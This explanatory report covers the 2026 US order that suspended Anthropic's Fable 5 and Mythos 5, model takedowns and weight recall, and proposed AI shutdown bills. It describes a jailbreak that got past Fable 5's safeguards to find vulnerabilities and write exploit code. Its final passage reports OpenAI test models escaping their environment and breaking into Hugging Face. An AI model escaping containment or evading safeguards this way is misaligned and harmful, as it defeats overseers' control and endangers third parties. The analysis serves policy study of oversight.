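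The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom would have been needed to fix the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes disabling the models for all customers as the "net effect" of the order. The company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

Anthropic could have applied for licences, but the letter called for individually validated ones, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The requirement took effect immediately, had no end date and carried criminal and civil penalties.

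Anthropic might have been able to keep a few vetted American customers online, though it would have had to check their employees too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made the order's downsides visible to American users. Still, Anthropic had only a few hours to act and faced the threat of prosecution, so it had good reason to choose a full shutdown, which was sure to satisfy the order.

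### A grave flaw or a narrow one?

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks, in a post on X, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. He described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

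In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic called the flaw narrow. It said the government had described the evidence only verbally and that the letter gave no details. The company had reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order. It said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Testers inside and outside the company, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

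With a 90-minute deadline, Anthropic could realistically only withdraw the models or refuse, so the offer to fix the flaw was probably of little use. The eventual fix required training a new classifier, and the government took until the end of June to approve the model's return.

Later tests supported Anthropic's description of the flaw. With the safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it lists as tested could reproduce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

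Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Moussouris told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report's findings justified.

The government has not published an evaluation supporting its view. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", which would put the government's own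 testers fairly close to the company's position.

On the public evidence, the specific flaw looks minor. The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none had surpassed the bar set by Mythos. This concern would justify close monitoring and fast repairs. But if any bypass is enough reason to withdraw a model, no provider can meet the standard, because every current model can be bypassed in some way.

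Some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. But the administration lifted the controls within three weeks, and well before Amazon's report, security officials had been worried about who could use Mythos. Both retaliation and security concerns may have played a part.

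### The legal theory behind the letter

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control what people may send out of the United States. It usually publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement starts immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

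Commerce had used such letters before, often to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it barred every foreign national in the world from accessing the models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which relied on two legal grounds:

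- **Emerging technology.** Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** Under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign military-intelligence users or uses.

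The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an American engineer shows a controlled design to a German colleague in Texas, that counts as exporting it to Germany.

Both grounds have weaknesses. The military-intelligence rule applies to a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also covered people from Britain and Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence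 requirement.

The emerging-technology provision sets out an interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2). In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed it. Kessler told the July hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't require one. That explains how BIS normally handles such letters, but it doesn't settle whether a letter that relies on section 4817 can skip that section's process.

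The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Commerce did not need their formal approval to impose the licence requirement on Anthropic.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 was a hosted model, so its users never received the weights. Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, on the legal site Lawfare, University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things that Commerce might claim to control: the weights, the dangerous outputs and any use of the running model. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face but finds some of these claims considerably stronger than others.

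The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only people who can access them, such as Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would not have stopped ordinary users from using Fable 5.

Treating the models' outputs as controlled technology is a more ambitious argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool could arguably be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to the user. But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

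Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a further problem with the argument about outputs. The letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name, but did not mention individual outputs or identify any controlled item that those outputs would help someone make. Mayer Brown similarly objects to treating the model itself as technology, because Commerce never specified what other item the model was necessary for.

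The last claim, about use of the model, is the broadest and the one the order most depended on. The Harvard essay argues that letting someone use a hosted model is not a "release" of it, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

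Congress also seems to have assumed that existing law did not go this far. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a hosted model gives away some of the technology even if the weights never move, because a foreign company could train its own model on the hosted model's answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this, which is known as distillation.

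The Harvard essay responds by comparing access to a model with object code, which a computer produces from the source code programmers write and which people mostly can't read. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code with a lot of effort, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export. The analogy is good, but it is weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion concerns releases inside the United States. Distilling a model may also be much easier than reconstructing a large program.

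The essay suggests another defence for Anthropic, based on an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. This defence conflicts somewhat with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, it is hard to argue that Anthropic has distributed it to them.

The government had no clearly better legal authority to use. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but the emergency-powers law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. That law also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Commerce could have put the models on its public control list, but the Trump administration had abandoned the Biden-era rule that created a category for model weights.

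Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein was more generous to the government but wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text probably weakened the government's case, because Commerce relied in it partly on a rule about specific countries and identified no particular dangerous output.

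### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

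Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* and says the case raised broader questions about government authority. Those questions remain open. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed its complaint, so a similarly short order could easily end before a court reaches the merits.

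Anthropic, which had the most at stake, complied with the order and negotiated. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate designation as a "supply chain risk" and was preparing to go public. A lawsuit might have established that the order was unlawful, but a settlement was likely to restore the models sooner.

### The conditions of return

Commerce first eased the order for Mythos 5, the more powerful model. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Because the letter approved whole organisations, nobody had to check the nationality of individual users. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models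 are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Mythos 5 was restored first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government knew who its approved users were, and those users needed its cyber abilities for defence. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its safety depended much more on the filters.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic had made one technical change and several promises. It trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and it promised to:

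- give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide researchers and computing power for joint work on AI security;
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June flaw would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. With a shared scale, the two sides might still have disagreed in June, but they could have argued about the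 same questions.

After 30 June, Commerce no longer required a licence for Mythos 5, but Anthropic at first kept it limited to approved US organisations and continued to "coordinate with the government" on giving it to other partners, including those abroad. The government thus kept some influence over who could use the model, even though no legal order was in force.

### What the shutdown achieved

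Both models were offline less than five hours after the letter arrived and about a day after Jassy's call with Bessent. OpenAI's 2025 rollback of GPT-4o took longer, about 24 hours, but OpenAI had to move everyone to an older version, while Anthropic only had to stop serving two models that had been public for three days.

The shutdown was as complete as the withdrawal of a hosted model can be. It went further than the order required, because American users also lost access. Anthropic kept the weights, so it was able to restore the service later.

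The shutdown did much less to keep the reported abilities from foreign users. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone abroad could have obtained the same results from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or a Chinese model throughout the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline. The shutdown did remove the chance that someone would find a more serious way round the safeguards and reach the abilities unique to Mythos 5. How much this mattered depends on how likely such a discovery was in June, which is hard to estimate from public evidence.

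The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but this is little evidence of how Fable 5 would respond to other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so the fix may partly shift the work of finding them to an older model.

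The classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that this would affect routine coding and debugging and said it would refine the system over the following weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the model worse after its return, with more limits on coding and refusals of basic biology questions, but it gives no measurements. The biology complaints are hard to attribute to the classifier, which is aimed at cybersecurity, and Fable 5 had restricted some biology questions from the start.

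### What it cost

Customers lost access to Fable 5 after some had already built it into their own products. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. But the model had been available for only three days, and Legion had good reason to stress the harm because it was seeking an urgent injunction. Most customers could presumably go back to Opus 4.8, which they had used before 9 June. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage.

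Security defenders objected most strongly. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

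Their argument is strongest for Mythos 5. Its users were vetted organisations that wanted to repair their own software, and they lost access for at least two weeks because of a flaw in another product's safeguards. The argument is less clear for Fable 5, because the shutdown also took the model away from any criminals who were using it. Nobody seems to have measured how many repairs the shutdown delayed or how many attacks it prevented.

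Anthropic's own losses from the order are hard to separate from those caused by its dispute with the Pentagon. In its share prospectus, Anthropic lists the June order among the government actions that could harm its business, and warns that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The shutdown was shorter than some expected. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, had given 22 July as its median estimate for Fable 5's return.

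The order also changed how other companies release models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, before a wider release in July. The White House had set up a voluntary review process earlier that month, but Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. Lutnick had also reserved the right, in the letter of 26 June, to change the licence requirements again.

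## Can a model be withdrawn after its weights have been copied?

Once people have copied a model's weights, its developer can remove the best-known download pages but not every copy. Working copies survived every removal described below. Takedowns can still make a model harder to find and run, which matters most when the people likely to misuse it have little skill or patience.

### How copies spread

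An ordinary download is an exact copy of the weights file. Anyone who has it can upload it to another account or site, creating a mirror. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent split the file into pieces that users send directly to each other. No single company hosts the file and can delete it, so it stays available as long as people keep sharing it.

People also make forks, or modified copies, by compressing a model, merging it with another or training it further. Compressing a model usually means storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. Merging can be as simple as averaging two models' weights. Further training of an image model often produces a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that steers a larger model towards a particular person, style or subject.

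These changes matter because a site can recognise a banned file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing even one weight produces a different hash.

| How the model spreads | Does the original's hash identify it? | Main obstacle to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror on another site | Yes | Each site has to cooperate |
| File-sharing network | Yes | No central host can delete it |
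| Compressed version | No | Someone has to recognise it by other means |
| Further training | No | The result may be a separate add-on file |
| Merge | No | It may have several parents with different owners |
| New model trained on outputs | No | Its weights may show no trace of the original |

### What survived four removals

Four well-known removals between 2022 and 2024 had different causes, and copies survived in each case.

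| Model | Removal | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4chan**, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from 4chan's politics board | Hugging Face blocked downloads in June 2022, within days, after more than 1,000 downloads | Copies on file-sharing networks |
| **LLaMA**, which Meta gave only to approved researchers | Someone leaked it in March 2023, about a week after its announcement, and Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies | File-sharing copies, compressed versions and retrained models |
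| **WizardLM-2**, from a Microsoft research team | The team removed it in April 2024, about a day after release, because it had skipped a required toxicity test | Re-uploads on Hugging Face, and paid services run by other companies |
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5**, an image model | Runway deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024, nearly two years after release, without explaining why | Mirrors on the same site and a very large number of forks |

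The LLaMA leak shows how quickly people can adapt a copied model. Within two weeks, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran compressed versions on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had built Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca was therefore both a fork of Meta's model and a derivative of OpenAI's. Stanford soon took its public demo offline, but other people could repeat the training for a few hundred dollars. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

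Licences also affected what the developers could do. Meta had restricted LLaMA to research and could send copyright complaints about leaked copies. Microsoft's team had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people redistribute a model, so the team had little legal basis for asking anyone to remove a copy. A developer that wants to be able to recall a model would need to reserve that right in the licence, though this would only influence people who comply with the licence.

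When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, many programs that fetched the model automatically from Runway's page stopped working until their developers pointed them to a mirror. The deletion probably inconvenienced legitimate users at least as much as anyone misusing the model.

### DeepSeek's weights on other companies' servers

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and redistribute them. By the end of the month, while Italy was acting against DeepSeek's app, Microsoft and Amazon had both put R1 on their cloud services. In late January, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 models based on R1, with 2.5 million downloads between them. The search company Perplexity ran R1 on its own servers and in February published a retrained version meant to answer questions that the original avoided for political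 reasons.

These copies did not undermine the Italian order, because the regulator was worried about personal data reaching DeepSeek. A question sent to R1 on a Microsoft server doesn't reach DeepSeek, so using another host may have been a reasonable solution for people who wanted the model but shared the regulator's concern. If the objection had been to something R1 could do, such as helping with cyberattacks, removing the app would have achieved very little.

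### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The best recent evidence on re-uploads comes from Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. In May 2025 it banned models designed to imitate real people, which users often used to make sexual images without the consent of the people shown. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation.

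In August 2024, Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people, but such requests persisted, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). In May 2025, the company went further and deleted the models themselves.

The ban affected tens of thousands of files. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804, about 15%, were tailored to imitate real people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* puts the number of models the ban would remove at 35,000. Civitai eventually deleted at least 50,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

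Users began saving the models before Civitai deleted them. The company had signalled a policy change and gave uploaders a short period before removal. By July more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face, often under uninformative names such as "Test model". The archivists had built a separate site where anyone could find the new copy of a model by entering its old name, link or hash.

Hugging Face's content policy already prohibited sexual content created without consent, but the company was slow to respond. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models after the publication sent it a list of links. It did not ban the most active uploaders.

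These counts suggest that about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within roughly two months. The share that survived was probably higher, since people could also keep copies privately or post them elsewhere. But many of the deleted models may have been hard to find by then, particularly those of lesser-known people.

Two later studies found that removed models were still circulating in 2026:

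- Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites restrict or prohibit. They found 23,947, mostly for sexual images or for copying characters that other people own. About 41% were copies that one site had mirrored from another. One archive listed 8,318 of the models, and 997 of these had already disappeared from Civitai.
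- Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where users exchange AI-generated sexual images of real people. Nearly all the sexual image models that users shared there came through one archive, and 63% of the models from that archive had been deleted from their original site at least once.

Wang and colleagues arrived at 12% by counting every model on the archive that met their definition, while Cui and colleagues arrived at 63% in the 4chan study by counting only the models that one community passed around. Much of the gap probably arises because people have more reason to link to an archive when the original page has gone. Neither figure shows how many deleted models survived, because both studies started with models that were still available.

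Civitai's ban may also have pushed some activity elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analysed 282,154 posts on 4chan and found that mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025. This is weak evidence of displacement, because the rise came about two months after the ban and could have had other causes.

### Can sites recognise the copies?

Exact copies are fairly easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues studied an archive that stored its backup files mainly on Hugging Face, and traced 3,820 files there to only 424 accounts. They recommend that sites share the hashes of models they remove. If Hugging Face had checked new uploads against Civitai's list of deleted models, it could have blocked exact copies even when they had uninformative names such as "Test model".

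Forks are harder to recognise, partly because nobody has a complete record of them. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) retrieved 2,556,240 model records from Hugging Face in February 2026 and built family trees from their tags and other descriptions. But uploaders don't have to name a parent model, and Hugging Face doesn't verify the names they give. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site documented no parent.

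Counts of a model's forks are therefore usually minimums. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 143 members of the family of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but this was a research sample and is little guide to the family's full size. The member with the most connections was a version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, not the base model. If Alibaba had removed only the base model, people could have kept building on that version.

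Some models also belong to more than one family. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* cites Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which combines models from Google and Alibaba. Anyone recalling either parent model would have to specify whether the recall covered Nvidia's model. Bills before the US Congress raise a similar question about modified models.

Researchers are developing ways to identify a fork from its weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) compares two models with other members of the same family to work out which is the ancestor. In a test on three families in which every model had been compressed, it correctly identified the direction of all 37 parent-child links. It also correctly placed nearly all merged models as descendants, but didn't identify which models had gone into each merge. *modelDNA* also tries to recover the proportions of a merge. It treats a false accusation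 as a worse error than a missed fork, which seems right if a match could lead a site to delete someone's work.

These methods require access to the suspected model's weights, so they could help Hugging Face check its own files but would not help much with a fork running on a private server. They also look for inherited weights, so they would probably miss a new model trained only on the original's answers. Model family trees leave out this kind of link too. For example, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights.

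### Withdrawn datasets

Withdrawn datasets provide an older record of what happens after a withdrawal. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The creators had withdrawn two of the collections in 2019: DukeMTMC, made from camera footage on a university campus, and MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of faces from the web. Both survived in copies and in new datasets that other researchers had made from them.

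The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes hundreds of papers based on problematic datasets, and notes that new datasets made from them can lose the originals' warnings. A researcher who downloads a derived dataset may therefore not know that its source was withdrawn. The same can happen with forks of AI models if their uploaders don't name the parent model.

Models can also outlive the data used to train them. LAION-5B, a dataset of links to billions of online images, was released in March 2022. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher found that it included links to child sexual abuse material, and LAION, the organisation behind it, took it offline. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that people had by then used the original to train Stable Diffusion models that remain in common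 use. Cleaning the dataset did not change those models and protected only future ones.

### How likely is a complete recall?

A recall becomes very difficult once many people have the weights, because any one of them can upload the model again. Suppose 300 people hold a copy, and each has a 1% chance of uploading it after a takedown. The chance that none of them does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one copy returns is about 95%. To bring that down to 5%, each holder's chance of uploading it would have to be less than one in 5,800.

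Now suppose the developer gave the weights only to four cloud companies, under contracts that require them to disable the model on request. If each company has a 99% chance of disabling the model, the chance that all four do so is 0.99⁴, or about 96%.

Both calculations assume independence, meaning that one holder's behaviour doesn't affect or predict another's. The assumption hardly matters for the four companies, because if each has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all succeed must be between 96% and 99%, even if they share software that could fail everywhere at once.

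The chance of a copy returning depends heavily on whether the 300 holders decide independently. If they all made the same decision, the chance would be only 1%. Real holders influence each other. A credible legal threat might deter most of them together, while an organised archiving effort like the one at Civitai can save thousands of models at once.

The 1% figure is also an assumption, and the Civitai case suggests that it may be too high for a typical file. Ghosh and colleagues cite about 15 million downloads of nearly 35,000 models of real people, or about 430 downloads each. If a tenth of these models returned and people acted independently, the chance that any one download led to a return would have been roughly one in 4,000. This estimate is rough because downloads were surely uneven and a few archivists did much of the uploading. But for a popular model, even a tiny chance is enough.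 With three million downloads, about what OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets each month, a one in a million chance per download also makes a return about 95% likely.

### Finding and running a surviving copy

The calculation counts a withdrawal as a complete failure if even one obscure copy remains. This is too strict for many purposes, because a user still has to find the copy, trust it and have a machine that can run it.

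Civitai made models easy to find. It showed large sample images next to each one, so visitors could see at a glance what it did (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). After the ban, people had to know about the archive or already have a link. An unfamiliar upload might also be mislabelled or contain malicious code, although a user who knows the original's hash can check that the file is the same.

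How hard a copy is to run depends mostly on its size. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found that 80% of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai were LoRAs. These files are small enough to share easily, and many work on a good home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is far larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and running them at a useful speed requires a cluster of specialised chips.

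Very large models may therefore spread less easily after a takedown than the Civitai evidence suggests. Most people will use such a model through a hosting company, which a regulator can identify and contact. But a government or well-funded criminal group could still run its own copy, and might be the user the regulator was most worried about.

### Do takedowns reduce casual use?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that takedowns are worthwhile even though determined users can get around them. They compare harmful models with pirated films and music, and cite a study which found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though people could still find the material if they tried harder. They expect making models harder to get to help especially with sexual deepfakes, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical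 skill.

The comparison with piracy is useful but imperfect. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy or rent it legally, which probably accounts for part of the effect. A person who wants to make sexual images of a classmate has no acceptable substitute, so they may give up or look for another tool.

Evidence from 4chan offers some support for the argument. *It Takes a Forum* counted 17,702 requests for someone else to generate an image and found that only 62 received a reply containing an image or a tool. The researchers' software probably missed some replies, but the low number suggests that many people wanted images they couldn't make themselves and didn't get them from the forum. Taking down models could keep more people from making or getting such images.

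But people without technical skills can also use commercial "nudify" apps without downloading a model. Newer video models can animate a single photograph, so a user no longer needs a LoRA trained on the target. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the material they collected depicted people who weren't celebrities, whereas the shared LoRAs for imitating particular people mostly targeted female celebrities. Removing those LoRAs therefore protects celebrities more than private individuals.

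Nobody seems to have measured how many abusive images people made before and after Civitai's ban, so its overall effect is uncertain. It probably reduced casual use of the banned models, since some never reappeared and the rest became harder to find. Making a model less convenient offers much less protection against dangers that a few skilled people could cause, such as a serious cyberattack.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

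Cui and colleagues conclude that model-sharing sites should focus on preventing harmful models from being published. Developers can act earlier by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the released weights never contain the knowledge.

Stable Diffusion is the clearest example of this. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2 but not version 1. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three terms associated with sexual images and found 128 results for version 2, compared with at least 179,000 for version 1. They also counted 186 sexual models based on version 2 and 37,075 based on version 1.

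Those differences partly reflect version 2's general unpopularity. Version 2 had about 20 sexual models based on it for every 100 non-sexual ones, compared with about 49 for version 1. By that measure the filter seems to have cut sexual use by more than half, though the raw counts suggest a much larger effect. Some users also abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images, so the filter may have reduced Stability AI's audience. The company appears to have gone back to training on sexual content for its next major model, SDXL, and sexual use rose again.

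Filtering training data doesn't always work, and other people can sometimes undo its effects. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from the training data for its Wan video model, but Cui and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the videos they collected to Wan. Alibaba published few details, so it's hard to tell whether the filter was weak or users retrained the model.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested the approach on language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological weapons from the training data. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, with little loss of other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

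Moonshot applied the idea to hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of how well the model exploits real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
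| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Much of its hacking ability probably comes from being good at programming in general, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

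The cuts may also have come too late to have their full effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably retained whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Someone with enough computing power could also train the released weights on the material that Moonshot had left out. An attacker could instead use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the same test.

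Moonshot planned to offer K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service for a short time before releasing their weights. It launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and aimed to publish the weights by 27 July. K3.1 Pro became available on 23 October, with its weights due by 4 November. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could have withdrawn either model almost completely by shutting down its servers and keeping the weights private.

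Outside testers can use this kind of gap to look for dangerous abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, describes the release of the weights as still to come. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was the strongest open-weight model the testers had measured at offensive cyber tasks, though well behind the best US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Eleven days is very little time to investigate such a result and fix the model, so a longer gap would make it easier to act on the findings while a full withdrawal is still possible.

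## How would the shutdown powers proposed in the US Congress work?

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the federal government an explicit power to shut down advanced AI models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before it caused any harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown after certain incidents. Congress had passed neither bill by the start of December, and both will lapse if they don't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

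### Two bills with different triggers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gave two recent events as reasons for the bill. In June, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. In July, OpenAI models under test, one of them unreleased, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

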